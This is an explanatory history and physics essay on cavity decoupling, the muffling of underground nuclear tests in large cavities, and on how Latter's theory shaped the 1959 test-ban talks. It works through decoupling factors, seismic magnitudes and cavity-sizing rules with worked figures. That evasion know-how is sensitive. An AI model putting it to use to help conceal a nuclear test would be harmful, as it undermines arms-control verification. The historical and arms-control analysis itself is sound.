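# Cavity decoupling and the politics of hypothetical nuclear test evasion

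## What is cavity decoupling, and why does it trouble a test ban?

Cavity decoupling is a way of muffling an underground nuclear explosion. Normally a tester packs the device tightly into rock, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record the blast. If the tester instead sets it off in a large underground cavity, the pressure spreads over a wide area of wall, the rock moves less and the seismic signal shrinks. The idea entered the test ban negotiations between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in 1959. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), people cited it for fifty years as one of the main obstacles to verifying a ban, although data from real decoupled nuclear explosions remained very sparse.

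People often confuse two figures for how much a cavity weakens the seismic signal from an explosion. The first is a prediction that the signal would be about 300 times weaker, which Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, brought into the debate in 1959. As Latter explained in *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (1960), this figure compares a shot in a large hole in salt with the same shot packed into tuff, the volcanic rock of the Nevada Test Site. The second comes from a measurement in 1966, when the United States fired a small device, code-named Sterling, in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was roughly 70 times weaker than a packed shot of the same size in salt would have produced.

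### From explosion to seismogram

Yield is the energy an explosion releases, measured in tons or kilotons (kt) of TNT equivalent. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kt. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground nuclear test, Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957. Rainier had a yield of 1.7 kt, and Sterling had a yield of 0.38 kt.

A nuclear device releases its energy in less than a microsecond. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, this creates a bubble of vaporised rock and bomb material at about a million degrees and several million atmospheres. The bubble drives a spherical shock wave outward, which crushes the rock and weakens as it travels. Where the shock is too weak to crush the rock, the rock compresses, springs back and oscillates a few times before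 returning to its original state. These oscillations travel on through the Earth as seismic waves. Decoupling depends on keeping the stress on the cavity wall below the rock's elastic limit, beyond which rock cracks or deforms permanently.

An explosion packed tightly in rock passes the most energy into seismic waves. Seismologists call such an explosion tamped, or fully coupled, and compare every claim about muffling against it.

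The fastest seismic waves are P waves, pulses of compression that move through the Earth's interior much as sound moves through air. S waves, which shake the rock at right angles to their direction of travel, arrive later. The negotiators of 1958 to 1963 worked almost entirely with P waves.

### Magnitude and the decoupling factor

To give an event a seismic magnitude, seismologists measure the size of a chosen wave on the record and correct it for distance and for conditions at the station. The scale is logarithmic: a wave ten times larger adds one unit. Getting from magnitude to yield takes a calibration against explosions of known yield, and the calibration changes from place to place. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, quote one relation for wet tuff in Nevada and one for Balapan, part of the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where $m$ is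 the magnitude and $Y$ the yield in kilotons:

$$m = 3.92 + 0.81\,\log_{10} Y \quad \text{(Nevada)}$$

$$m = 4.45 + 0.75\,\log_{10} Y \quad \text{(Balapan)}$$

A tamped 1 kt shot therefore registers about magnitude 3.9 in Nevada and about 4.5 in Kazakhstan. A magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kt in Nevada but only 2.5 kt at Balapan.

The rock immediately around the device also affects the size of the seismic signal. American scientists found in the early 1960s that a test in loose alluvium gave a signal a seventh as large as a test in tuff and a fourteenth as large as one in granite. Testing in alluvium instead of tuff could therefore reduce the magnitude by 0.85 units without a cavity, though the ground above would most likely collapse and leave a visible hole.

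The decoupling factor is the size of the signal from a tamped explosion divided by the size of the signal from a cavity explosion of the same yield. Given how much tamped shots differ from rock to rock, the number means little until one knows the reference rock. By 1960 Latter had a figure of about 120 for salt against salt, from trials with chemical explosives, and he put the remaining factor of two or three down to the difference between tamped shots in tuff and in salt. The frequency of the waves matters as well. The Office of Technology Assessment gave a factor of about 70 for a fully decoupled explosion at low frequencies but probably only 7 to 10 at high ones. ("Fully" decoupled means that the wall stays within its elastic limit. Some signal always gets out.)

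Since magnitude is a logarithm of amplitude, a decoupling factor $D$ lowers it by $\log_{10} D$:

| Decoupling factor | Drop in magnitude | A tamped shot of magnitude 4.0 becomes | A 10 kt cavity shot resembles a tamped shot of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1 kt |
| 70 | 1.85 | 2.15 | about 140 tons |
| 300 | about 2.5 | 1.5 | about 33 tons |

The last column divides the yield by the decoupling factor, as the National Research Council does when it compares a fully decoupled 10 kt explosion to a tamped one of about 150 tons. This assumes that signal size is proportional to yield, which is only roughly true under the Nevada and Balapan relations.

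Dividing a test's yield by a decoupling factor is also open to misuse. A recurring claim is that a 70 kt test can pass for a 1 kt test and so escape detection. The National Research Council calls this "doubly false" because nobody could fully decouple a 70 kt explosion, and the present monitoring network would detect a 1 kt signal with confidence anyway. The Sterling test demonstrated a decoupling factor of about 70, but for an explosion of only 0.38 kt.

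### Detection and identification

Detection means noticing that a seismic event happened and working out where. Identification means establishing that it was an explosion and not an earthquake. To monitor a test ban, analysts must also distinguish nuclear explosions from mine and quarry blasts.

Modern seismometers can sense very small motions, so background noise from wind, ocean waves and traffic sets the limit on detection. Even so, in July 1985 a seismic array in Norway recorded a 0.25 kt Soviet test from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times the noise. The threshold for identification is always higher than for detection, because analysts need a clear signal to classify an event.

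More than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union could easily be ruled out as nuclear tests because they were either too deep or in an implausible place. For the rest, seismologists look at how the source moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides and produces mainly P waves, while an earthquake, in which two blocks of crust slip past each other, produces mainly S waves. The first P wave from an explosion should also push the ground upward at every distant station, whereas the first from an earthquake should pull it downward at some of them. In 1958 this "first motion" was the only criterion the experts accepted. Quarry blasts are hard to distinguish from small nuclear tests because they are also explosions and produce similar waves.

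When negotiations began, detecting an underground explosion was much easier than identifying it. Scoville described the 1958 technical talks in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released. He reported that the proposed worldwide network would detect underground explosions of 1 kt but distinguish only a small percentage of them from earthquakes. He added that without inspectors on the ground, nobody could positively identify even a large explosion deep underground, because the tester could always call it an earthquake.

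Muffling makes both tasks harder. It brings the signal closer to the noise and moves the test into a magnitude range where earthquakes are far more common. Estimates from the early 1960s put shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union at about 40 a year above magnitude 4.75 and about 170 above 4.0. A drop of 0.75 in magnitude therefore roughly quadruples the number of events an analyst must rule out, and a decoupling factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by more than twice that. For the salt dome at Azgir in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union set off nuclear explosions in the 1970s, the National Research Council estimates that fully decoupled shots of 1 and 10 kt would register at magnitudes of 2.4 and 3.4.

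### The treaties

Four dates give the outline of the diplomacy.

- 1958: at the Conference of Experts in Geneva, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists agreed on a design for a worldwide monitoring network, with data from a single underground nuclear test, Rainier, to guide them.
- 1963: the Limited Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.
- 1974: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped American and Soviet underground weapon tests at 150 kt.
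- 1996: the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) banned nuclear explosions everywhere and set up an international monitoring network, but it is not in force.

The 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests, partly because governments thought they could not monitor such tests with seismology. Richards and Zavales recount that more than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

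Decoupling poses little problem for a treaty that limits tests to 150 kt. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that no state could secretly build a cavity large and strong enough to decouple even 10 kt, and that such a test would stand a good chance of being detected if one did. A ban on all tests is more vulnerable because every monitoring network has some yield below which it cannot monitor with confidence, and decoupling raises that yield. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* makes this an objection of principle, calling a verifiable comprehensive ban a contradiction in terms because no technology can give absolute assurance that very small tests have not occurred. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion, arguing that a state could still reasonably join if the treaty's benefits outweighed whatever a cheat might gain by testing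 below the monitoring threshold.

The threshold depends heavily on the evasion scenario (a described way of breaking an agreement unnoticed). In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment held that seismic networks could detect and identify explosions below 1 kt with confidence if nobody took special steps to hide them. Assuming that a determined cheat might use decoupling, most experts thought the same instruments could monitor only a threshold of around 5 kt, even with a good network inside the Soviet Union and strict limits on opportunities for decoupling. Individual opinions ran from 1 to 10 kt.

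### Why silence settles so little

Suppose that a network listens for a year and records nothing suspicious. That counts against the charge of secret testing only to the extent that the network would have caught a secret test. Let $d$ be the chance of catching one, and leave false alarms aside. By Bayes' rule, a year of silence changes the odds that a test took place as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1 - d)$$

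If $d$ is 0.9, silence cuts the odds tenfold. If $d$ is 0.05, silence cuts them by a twentieth, which will change nobody's mind.

In its strongest form, the decoupling scenario puts $d$ close to zero. Latter claimed in 1960 that a 100 kt explosion in a suitable cavity would make a signal too weak for the network planned at Geneva even to detect. If he was right, that network could not distinguish a state that cheated this way from one that complied, because it would record no test from either.

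Better instruments raise $d$ for a test of any given size, but someone who still believes in the scenario can then suppose a smaller test that falls below the new threshold. More sensitive stations also pick up more small earthquakes and quarry blasts that analysts cannot classify, and a suspicious government can take any of these for a muffled bomb.

The scenario could still be refuted, because it rests on claims that people can check without waiting for anyone to cheat. These are that a hole of a given size weakens the signal by a given factor, and that engineers can build such a hole without attracting notice. $d$ also depends on more than seismometers. The Office of Technology Assessment listed satellite surveillance, air sampling for radioactive debris, intercepted communications, defectors and on-site inspections, any of which might expose a test that made no useful seismic signal.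 Repeated tests also increase the risk of exposure. If each test carried an independent one-in-five chance of exposure, a series of five would escape exposure only about a third of the time.

Monitoring cannot, however, supply the starting odds for the calculation. To show how much these odds matter, the Office of Technology Assessment imagined a treaty that requires each party to stay on its own side of a frozen river, and an observer who finds marks on the ice. An observer who believes that the ice is thin, the water deep and the far bank worthless will doubt that anyone crossed. An observer who believes that the ice is thick and the far bank valuable may well think the same marks are footprints.

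## How does a large cavity weaken the seismic signal?

A cavity of a given size weakens the signal by an amount that depends on how the rock responds to pressure. In early 1959 Latter and three RAND colleagues, LeLevier, Martinelli and McMillan, worked out a theory of this effect that needs only a few lines of algebra. Their journal article, *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, appeared in 1961. Heusinkveld, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, restated the theory in *Calculations on Seismic Coupling of Underground Explosions in Salt* (1981) and compared it with a computer model of explosions in salt. The formulas are easiest to follow in that version.

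### What a tamped shot does to the rock

A tamped shot makes its own cavity. A rule of thumb in *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* puts the radius at 55 feet times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, or about 17 m for 1 kt. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, seismic recordings at Rainier Mesa in Nevada point to a loss of rock strength much further out, to about 500 feet times the same cube root, or 150 m for 1 kt.

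Salt behaves in much the same way. The United States fired Sterling in the cavity left by Salmon, an earlier tamped shot of 5.3 kt. The cavity's radius was initially an estimated 22 m, but shrank to about 17 m within months as the salt crept back. Cores drilled afterwards showed tiny fractures out to about 120 m.

The explosion drives material outward, which permanently displaces the intact rock beyond the damaged zone. According to a theory by Latter, Martinelli and Edward Teller, this displacement determines the size of the distant signal at low frequencies. Haskell built on that theory in *A static theory of the seismic coupling of a contained underground explosion* (1961).

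Seismologists measure the displacement with a quantity called the reduced displacement potential, $\psi$. Once the shaking has died away,

$$\psi = r^2 z$$

where $z$ is the outward displacement that remains at a distance $r$ from the explosion. In elastic rock $z$ falls off as $1/r^2$, so $\psi$ is the same at every distance. It has the units of a volume: $4\pi\psi$ is the volume of rock that the explosion has pushed outward through any sphere drawn around the damaged zone. For a tamped shot in salt, Heusinkveld calculated a $\psi$ of about 500 cubic metres per kiloton. A 1 kt shot therefore pushes about 6,300 cubic metres of rock outward for good.

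### The same energy in a cavity

In a large cavity the energy goes first into the gas, which then presses on the wall. Once the pressure has evened out,

$$P = \frac{(\gamma - 1)E}{V} = \frac{3(\gamma - 1)E}{4\pi a^3}$$

where $P$ is the gas pressure, $E$ the energy of the explosion (1 kt is about $4.19 \times 10^{12}$ joules), $V$ the volume of the cavity and $a$ its radius. The symbol $\gamma$ stands for a property of the gas, the ratio of its enthalpy to its internal energy, and is about 1.2 here. Doubling the radius cuts the pressure by a factor of eight.

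Heusinkveld calculated the effects of a 1 kt explosion in salt at 828 m, the depth of the Sterling test. The overlying rock, or overburden, exerts a pressure of 18.1 megapascals (MPa) at that depth, about 180 atmospheres.

| Cavity radius before the shot (m) | Initial gas pressure (MPa) | Cavity radius after the shot (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 1,729 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 217 | 14.9 |
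| 15 | 69 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 29 | 20.0 |
| 25 | 13 | 25.0 |

Explosions in a 1 m hole and a 10 m hole both leave a cavity of about 15 m, because the gas keeps crushing and pushing the salt outward until the pressure has dropped far enough. If the hole is initially about 20 m or larger, the wall hardly moves.

As the hole grows, the signal first strengthens and then weakens. In Heusinkveld's calculations, a hole of 2 m radius raises $\psi$ from about 500 to about 800 cubic metres, so a small hole is worse for the tester than none. (A plausible reason is that less of the energy goes into vaporising and melting rock.) The signal stays strong up to a radius of about 10 m and then drops quickly, to a $\psi$ of about 5 cubic metres at 20 m. A tester whose hole is somewhat too small therefore still gets partial decoupling, a smaller reduction in the signal.

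The overburden helps the tester because deep rock can take more gas pressure than shallow rock before it yields. Rock around an empty cavity is already under compression, and nothing inside the cavity pushes back, so there is shear stress at the wall before the explosion. Gas pressure first relieves this stress, which builds up again in the opposite direction only after the gas pressure exceeds the overburden pressure.

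### Why a still larger hole brings no further gain

Suppose now that the cavity is large enough for the rock to stay elastic. For a sudden, lasting rise in pressure $P$ on the wall, elastic theory gives

$$\psi = \frac{P a^3}{4\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the modulus of rigidity, a measure of how stiffly the rock resists shearing. Putting in the gas pressure from the earlier formula gives

$$\psi = \frac{3(\gamma - 1)E}{16\pi\mu}$$

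Once the rock is elastic, $\psi$ does not depend on the radius of the hole. A larger hole lowers the pressure on the wall, but $\psi$ also grows with the volume of the hole, and the two effects cancel exactly. Only the energy of the explosion, the gas and the stiffness of the rock matter. The added cost of digging a larger hole therefore provides a margin of safety but does not weaken the low-frequency signal further.

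With Heusinkveld's value of $\mu$ for salt, 13.9 billion pascals, the formula gives 3.6 cubic metres per kiloton. A 1 kt explosion would push the wall of a 25 m cavity outward by about 6 millimetres and displace about 45 cubic metres of rock instead of 6,300.

At a distance $r$, the low-frequency strength of the seismic wave is

$$\hat z(0) = \frac{\psi}{c\,r}$$

where $c$ is the speed of P waves in the rock. This is a form of the RAND group's result. In one and the same rock, the decoupling factor at low frequencies is simply the $\psi$ of the tamped shot divided by the $\psi$ of the cavity shot. For salt that is 500 divided by 3.6, or about 140. Both quantities grow in proportion to the yield, so in theory a single factor holds for all yields, provided that the tester enlarges the hole to match.

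The RAND figure of 300 is based on Rainier as the tamped shot. The rock 110 m from Rainier moved 15 cm, which gives a $\psi$ of about 1,800 cubic metres. The formula gives about 6 cubic metres for a shot of Rainier's yield, 1.7 kt, in a salt cavity, so the ratio is very close to 300 if one ignores the difference in wave speed between the two rocks. Herbst, Werth and Springer made the same comparison in *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* (1961) and also got about 300.

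*Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* reported a different number to the president's science adviser in March 1959. A White House panel, starting from the same Rainier measurement, had estimated that a cavity in hard rock would reduce the signal about 700 times. The choice of rock explains little of the gap. With the panel's density and wave speed, the formula above gives only about 360, assuming $\gamma$ is still 1.2 and the rock's elastic constants have the same ratio as those of salt. Latter sat on the panel, so even closely connected calculations differed by a factor of about two before anyone had fired a shot to check them.

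The derivation also assumes a spherical cavity, but at low frequencies a cavity's volume affects the seismic signal more than its shape does. Leith (2001), in *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing*, cites calculations in which salt cavities four times as long as they were wide still decoupled explosions effectively.

### Why the reduction is smaller at high frequencies

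All of this concerns waves that oscillate slowly. A P wave needs a time of $a/c$ to travel one cavity radius. For oscillations much slower than that, the push on the wall is a single shove and only its total size counts. Faster oscillations depend on the details of how the wall moves. The changeover comes at the corner frequency,

$$f_0 = \frac{c}{2\pi a}$$

In salt like that around the Salmon cavity, a sudden and lasting pressure on the wall produces a wave whose strength at frequency $f$ is

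$$|\hat z(f)| = \frac{\psi}{c\,r}\cdot\frac{1}{\left|\,1 + i\,(f/f_0) - \tfrac{3}{4}\,(f/f_0)^2\,\right|}$$

where $i$ is the square root of minus one. Well below $f_0$ the second fraction is close to 1 and the spectrum is flat. Well above $f_0$ the strength falls off as $1/f^2$.

For Sterling, with a 17 m cavity and a wave speed of about 4,360 metres per second, the simple theory predicts a corner frequency of about 41 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). The first analysis of the records put it near 10 Hz, which would have been a serious failure of the theory. *Sterling revisited* reported that this analysis had not properly accounted for noise, and that a new analysis of the records agreed almost perfectly with the theory.

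A tamped shot acts on the distant rock like a much larger source, because the rock responds elastically only from the edge of the damaged zone outward. Several estimates from the ground motion put the effective radius of Salmon at about 170 m. That scales to about 70 m for a tamped shot of Sterling's yield, with a corner frequency of about 10 Hz.

Between 10 and 41 Hz, the tamped shot's signal falls with frequency while the cavity shot's stays flat, so the ratio between them shrinks. Far above both corner frequencies, the formula multiplies the decoupling factor by $(17/70)^2$, or about 0.06, which would reduce a factor of 70 to about 4. This estimate is crude because a tamped shot does not produce one clean step in pressure at the edge of the damaged zone, but it is not far from the 7 to 10 that the Office of Technology Assessment considered probable.

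In Heusinkveld's calculations, moving a 1 kt explosion from a 2 m hole to a 25 m hole weakened the lowest frequencies by a factor of 233, but weakened the peak of the outgoing pulse, which contains high as well as low frequencies, by a factor of only 48. At high frequencies, a still larger hole weakens the signal further because it lowers the corner frequency, above which the signal falls off.

How much this helps the monitors depends on where their stations are. The Berkner panel assumed that the network planned at Geneva would have to rely on signals from more than 2,000 km away, and only frequencies below 1 Hz travel that far easily. A cavity would need a radius of nearly 700 m to have a corner frequency that low, so the full low-frequency decoupling factor would apply to any smaller cavity. With extra stations 170 km apart, the panel expected the network to record waves of about 10 Hz,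 and it halved its factor from 700 to 350 for a signal the size of a tamped 1 kt shot. The panel therefore still thought that a 350 kt explosion could pass for a 1 kt one, if someone could build a large enough cavity.

### How large the hole has to be

The gas pressure is proportional to yield divided by volume, and the pressure that the rock can bear rises with depth. The usual rule follows from these two facts. Murphy, Kitov and colleagues (1996), in *Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities*, call it the simplified Latter criterion:

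$$V \propto \frac{W}{P_0}$$

where $W$ is the yield and $P_0$ the overburden pressure. The radius therefore grows only with the cube root of the yield. Ten times the yield needs ten times the volume but only 2.15 times the radius. A cavity at half the depth needs twice the volume and a radius about 26 percent larger.

The Berkner panel did not know how much pressure the rock could bear, so it assumed 50 atmospheres. At that pressure, the cavity needs 150,000 cubic metres per kiloton, which for one kiloton is a sphere of 33 m radius. The panel's rule of thumb was one atmosphere of overburden pressure for every 5 m of depth, so the weight of the rock reaches 50 atmospheres at only 250 m.

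Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960), in *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*, specified a smaller hole for salt at a depth of about a kilometre. They gave its volume as 70 cubic metres per ton of explosive energy, which for one kiloton is 70,000 cubic metres, or a radius of about 26 m. The gas in such a hole would settle at about 120 atmospheres, compared with an overburden pressure of about 200 by the panel's rule. Latter wanted this margin so that the wall would stay elastic even when the shock wave in the gas struck it and bounced back.

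Leith uses the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 radii for a 1 kt explosion at a depth of 828 m, which are 25 m in salt and 20 m in granite. The radius for granite is poorly known. The four rules compare as follows.

| Assumption | Volume per kiloton (m³) | Radius for 0.38 kt (m) | Radius for 1 kt (m) | Radius for 10 kt (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that bears 50 atmospheres | 150,000 | 24 | 33 | 71 |
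| Salt at about 1 km | 70,000 | 18.5 | 26 | 55 |
| Salt at 828 m | 65,000 | 18 | 25 | 54 |
| Granite at 828 m | 34,000 | 14.5 | 20 | 43 |

Sterling's 17 m cavity was too small for its 0.38 kt explosion by either of the rules for salt. The required volume by Latter's figure is 26,600 cubic metres, and the cavity measured 19,600, about a quarter less. That figure is for a depth of one kilometre, but Sterling was at 828 m. Correcting for the shallower depth makes the cavity more than a third too small.

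Sterling meets a looser test for full decoupling, which requires only that the gas pressure in the cavity settle below the overburden pressure. Heusinkveld calculated that it settled at about 17 MPa, and the overburden pressure was 18.1 MPa. Sterling is therefore best seen as close to the threshold for full decoupling, and a somewhat larger cavity might have weakened the seismic signal a little more.

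A shallower cavity must be larger to muffle the same explosion equally well. To muffle 1 kt as well as Sterling's cavity muffled 0.38 kt, a cavity at Sterling's depth would need a radius of about 23.5 m. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a cavity in limestone at 290 m would need a radius of about 32 m, which gives it two and a half times the volume.

### What the Berkner panel did not know

The panel described the theory's weak points in its report. It expected further calculation to resolve some of them but thought that only experiments could determine the strength of the rock and the effect of cracks.

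The panel's figure of 50 atmospheres was an assumption about the strength of the rock, and later work shows that predicted decoupling depends strongly on that strength. Salt cores from the site of the Salmon test failed in the laboratory at a shear stress of 32.6 MPa, but Heusinkveld had to assume 8 MPa to reproduce the ground motion recorded around Salmon. For the salt around the Sterling cavity, the best fit was 4 MPa. The model predicted a low-frequency decoupling factor of 108 for Sterling with 8 MPa and 65 with 4 MPa, which was much nearer to the measurement. Because these strengths were chosen to fit the data, they are weak evidence that the salt was that weak. Seismic waves travelled more slowly through the salt near the cavity after Salmon, which offers some independent support because it suggests that the explosion had altered the salt.

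The salt around an empty cavity at 828 m can yield even before the shot, because the shear stress on the wall is about 13.6 MPa and the salt in Heusinkveld's model yields at 8 MPa. The salt then flows inward a little until the stress evens out. Latter and colleagues calculated that this flow makes no difference to a full-size cavity. Heusinkveld's results for Sterling suggest that it can matter when the cavity is slightly too small and an earlier explosion has damaged the wall.

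The panel called itself "entirely ignorant" about cracks. When gas pushes on the wall of a spherical cavity, the wall stretches sideways like the skin of a balloon. If the cavity is ideal, the weight of the surrounding rock keeps the wall in compression until the gas pressure exceeds three times the overburden pressure. An open crack removes that protection because a cracked wall cannot resist the stretching, so the cavity expands much further. If gas also flows into the crack, it can force the rock apart once its pressure exceeds the overburden pressure. The panel therefore regarded a gas pressure equal to the overburden pressure as safe with or without cracks. It suggested that salt would probably have the fewest cracks, especially if the cavity was washed out with water. An investigator found fractures running 7 to 9 feet into the wall of a salt cavity in Louisiana after large chemical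 charges had exploded there, but the cavity was far too small for the charges, so the fractures provide little evidence about a cavity of the proper size.

The panel also worried about heat. It calculated that air thinned to a hundredth of its normal density, at a pressure of 50 atmospheres, would reach a temperature of 10 electronvolts, or more than 100,000 degrees. The surface of the wall would boil off, and the escaping material would push the wall outward as exhaust pushes a rocket. The panel estimated that this effect was probably unimportant, and it proposed putting thin foils inside the cavity to absorb heat if its estimates proved wrong.

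The formulas also treat the pressure as one smooth step, whereas a real explosion can send a shock through the gas that hits the wall, bounces back to the centre and returns. To avoid this, the panel wanted the cavity filled with a light gas such as hydrogen, or with thin air, so that radiation would spread the energy before a shock could form. The panel left the effects of any remaining shocks and of the expanding bomb material for later calculation.

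For Sterling, Heusinkveld calculated a first pressure spike of 162 MPa at the wall, nearly ten times the pressure at which the gas settled, and 242 MPa for a device with 6.5 times the mass. Including the spikes barely changed the calculated peak motion, because the gas moved back and forth several times faster than the cavity could respond. The heavier gas from chemical explosives oscillates at about the cavity's natural frequency, and in several chemical shots where the salt stayed elastic, the step formula gave a third of the measured peak motion. Latter had noticed the difference in timing by 1960 and argued that chemical trials with overloaded cavities would, if anything, understate how well a nuclear shot decouples.

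The panel had not examined surface waves, slow waves that travel along the ground and might help detect a muffled shot. It also found that the theory predicted a signal about 30 times smaller than seismometers had recorded from open-air explosions of the same yield. One would not expect a bomb that barely touches the ground to shake it more than a bomb sealed inside it, and the panel called this a paradox that "should be cleared up". A likely explanation is that the blast wave from an air explosion sweeps across the ground at roughly the speed of seismic surface waves and keeps feeding energy into them. Gas in a closed cavity pushes on the whole wall at once, so it cannot build up a wave this way.

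## How did an untested theory change the test-ban talks of 1959?

The theory of the big hole reached President Eisenhower's science advisers in January 1959, eleven months before the first American experiment to check it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a test ban in Geneva for just over two months, and had stopped testing while they talked. The negotiators were working from the report of the 1958 Conference of Experts, which expected a network of 170 control posts to detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to 5 kt. If the theory was right, a country with a large enough hole could set off an explosion hundreds of times larger without those posts detecting it.

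### Teller's search for loopholes

The theory came out of a deliberate search for ways to cheat. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, deeply distrusted the Soviet Union and believed that further testing would mainly benefit the West. In their early 1958 book *Our Nuclear Future*, he and Latter wrote that the Russians were certainly ingenious enough to devise secret methods of testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes official records of Teller's lobbying that year. In August he was already arguing that a tester could dampen the seismic signal, but Carson Mark of the Los Alamos laboratory disagreed. In September Teller spoke of reducing the signal modestly, apparently to a third or a tenth, and asked for a treaty that would permit underground tests too small for the network to detect.

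*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) gives a fuller account of what followed, based partly on interviews with the participants. After the Conference of Experts, Teller asked scientists at Livermore and RAND to look for ways to evade the proposed network. They considered setting off a device inside a mountain, in a large porous container like an eggshell, and in an expandable one like a lung. None looked very practical, but Teller still planned to present them to the President's Science Advisory Committee, which was due to visit Livermore in January.

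Shortly before the visit, Latter returned to an idea that Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist on the president's committee, had rejected at the Conference of Experts. Bethe had calculated that a large cavity could not muffle an explosion. Latter found no mistake in Bethe's calculations but concluded that they did not apply to a cavity large enough for the rock to stay elastic. In January his case was still only half quantitative, but he estimated that such a cavity would muffle an explosion by a factor of several hundred. Teller was convinced enough to drop every other scheme from the presentation. The committee, including Bethe, immediately accepted the theory in general terms. The source for the committee's reaction is a book by Teller, but Bethe's later conduct supports it. The historian Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, dates the theory to 1958, which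 fits if Latter began his calculations at the very end of that year.

The theory stayed secret for most of 1959 because officials feared that publishing it would teach the Soviet Union how to cheat. RAND circulated Latter's paper within the government on 30 March, but the public did not see it until 22 December. In the meantime, Americans argued in public about the seismic data from Hardtack II, a series of American tests in the autumn of 1958. People who doubted that anyone could police a ban had to cite those data even when decoupling worried them more, and their opponents could not answer the decoupling argument because nobody had made it in public.

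The Hardtack II data alone made the talks harder. Two underground shots in Nevada, Logan and Blanca, led American scientists to lower their magnitude for the earlier Rainier test from 4.25 to 4.06. The change was well within the measurement error of 0.4, but if an explosion of a given yield makes a weaker signal, more earthquakes resemble it. On 5 January 1959 the American delegation told the Geneva conference that the number of unidentified earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more was at least ten times what the experts had estimated. Three weeks earlier, the West had proposed on-site inspection of every such event. The experts had expected 20 to 100 a year worldwide, and by March the American estimate was 1,500. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, accused the Western powers of trying to undermine the conference or create openings for espionage.

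### The Berkner panel

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, had set up the panel under Lloyd Berkner in December 1958 to find ways to restore the network's performance after Hardtack II. After Latter presented his theory, some scientists argued that the panel should also study concealment, and Killian agreed in late February. The panel met on 5 and 6 March. Both Latter and Bethe signed its report on concealment.

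If a cavity reduced the seismic signal 700 times, as the panel calculated, a tester could in principle hide a 3.5-megaton explosion from a network meant to detect 5 kt. The panel added that the size and cost of the hole would make such a test very difficult. This was an understatement, since by the panel's own rule of thumb the cavity would have to be a kilometre across.

For its formal conclusion the panel chose a much more cautious figure, a reduction by "a factor of ten or more", which it could support with an observation. Evans, one of the Hardtack II shots, had produced a signal ten times weaker than that of Tamalpais, a shot of about the same yield, although nobody had tried to muffle Evans. Berkner told Killian that a much greater factor was possible in principle, but that only experiments could show how much of it a tester would get in practice. The panel wanted a series of chemical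 explosions leading up to full-scale nuclear ones.

Jacobson and Stein call the figure of ten grossly misleading, because Latter was privately estimating 300 and Bethe 700. They have a good case that the public was misled, since by their account the findings released in June 1959 mentioned only a factor of ten or more. The case is weaker for people inside the government, because Killian received the figure of 700, the reasons for doubting it and the request for tests in the same seven pages.

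Testing the theory with nuclear explosions would have broken the moratorium on which the negotiations depended, so for the time being physicists could only use chemical explosives.

### Killian's proposal to share the secret

In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, Killian wrote to George Kistiakowsky, his successor as science adviser. He suggested that the United States tell the Soviet Union everything about the "Latter Hole", including the uncertainties, and propose joint experiments with nuclear explosions. Killian doubted that anything less than a nuclear test would convince people either way.

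Killian almost certainly wrote this memorandum in July 1959. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists documents by date and places it between papers with file numbers dated 10 and 31 July. Killian also mentions a position paper that senior officials had considered on a Thursday. On Thursday, 23 July, they approved a plan for a limited agreement, so he probably wrote within a few days of that meeting.

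Killian expected the United States to benefit whether or not the Soviets accepted. If they accepted, both sides would get evidence. Large decoupling factors might force the United States to give up on monitoring underground tests, while small ones would give it a solid basis for designing a detection system. If the Soviets refused, the United States would at least have shown the world that it wanted the facts. Killian hoped the tests would take two years rather than three to five.

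The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, which records a meeting later that summer, helps explain why the hole mattered so much to weapons policy. The weapons laboratories believed that they could double the yield of many missile warheads by testing mock-ups underground at 20 to 100 kt. Douglas Dillon of the State Department concluded that a ban on underground tests would be dangerous, presumably because Soviet laboratories could run such tests in secret. Kistiakowsky replied that this was true only if the Latter Hole worked, because an improved Geneva network would otherwise detect such tests readily. He said the theory was generally accepted, but no experiment supported it and nobody knew whether the holes could be built. Killian had just met British scientists in London, who also accepted the theory but doubted the engineering.

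The government carried out only half of Killian's plan. It disclosed the theory in Geneva in December 1959, but the two sides never tested it together. The United States conducted the Sterling test on its own in 1966.

### Technical Working Group 2

For most of 1959 Moscow refused to reopen the technical questions. Tsarapkin gave way in November, and experts from the three countries met as Technical Working Group 2 from 25 November to 18 December. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, who led the Americans, wanted to reassess what the 1958 network could do. Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet delegation, refused to reopen the 1958 conclusions.

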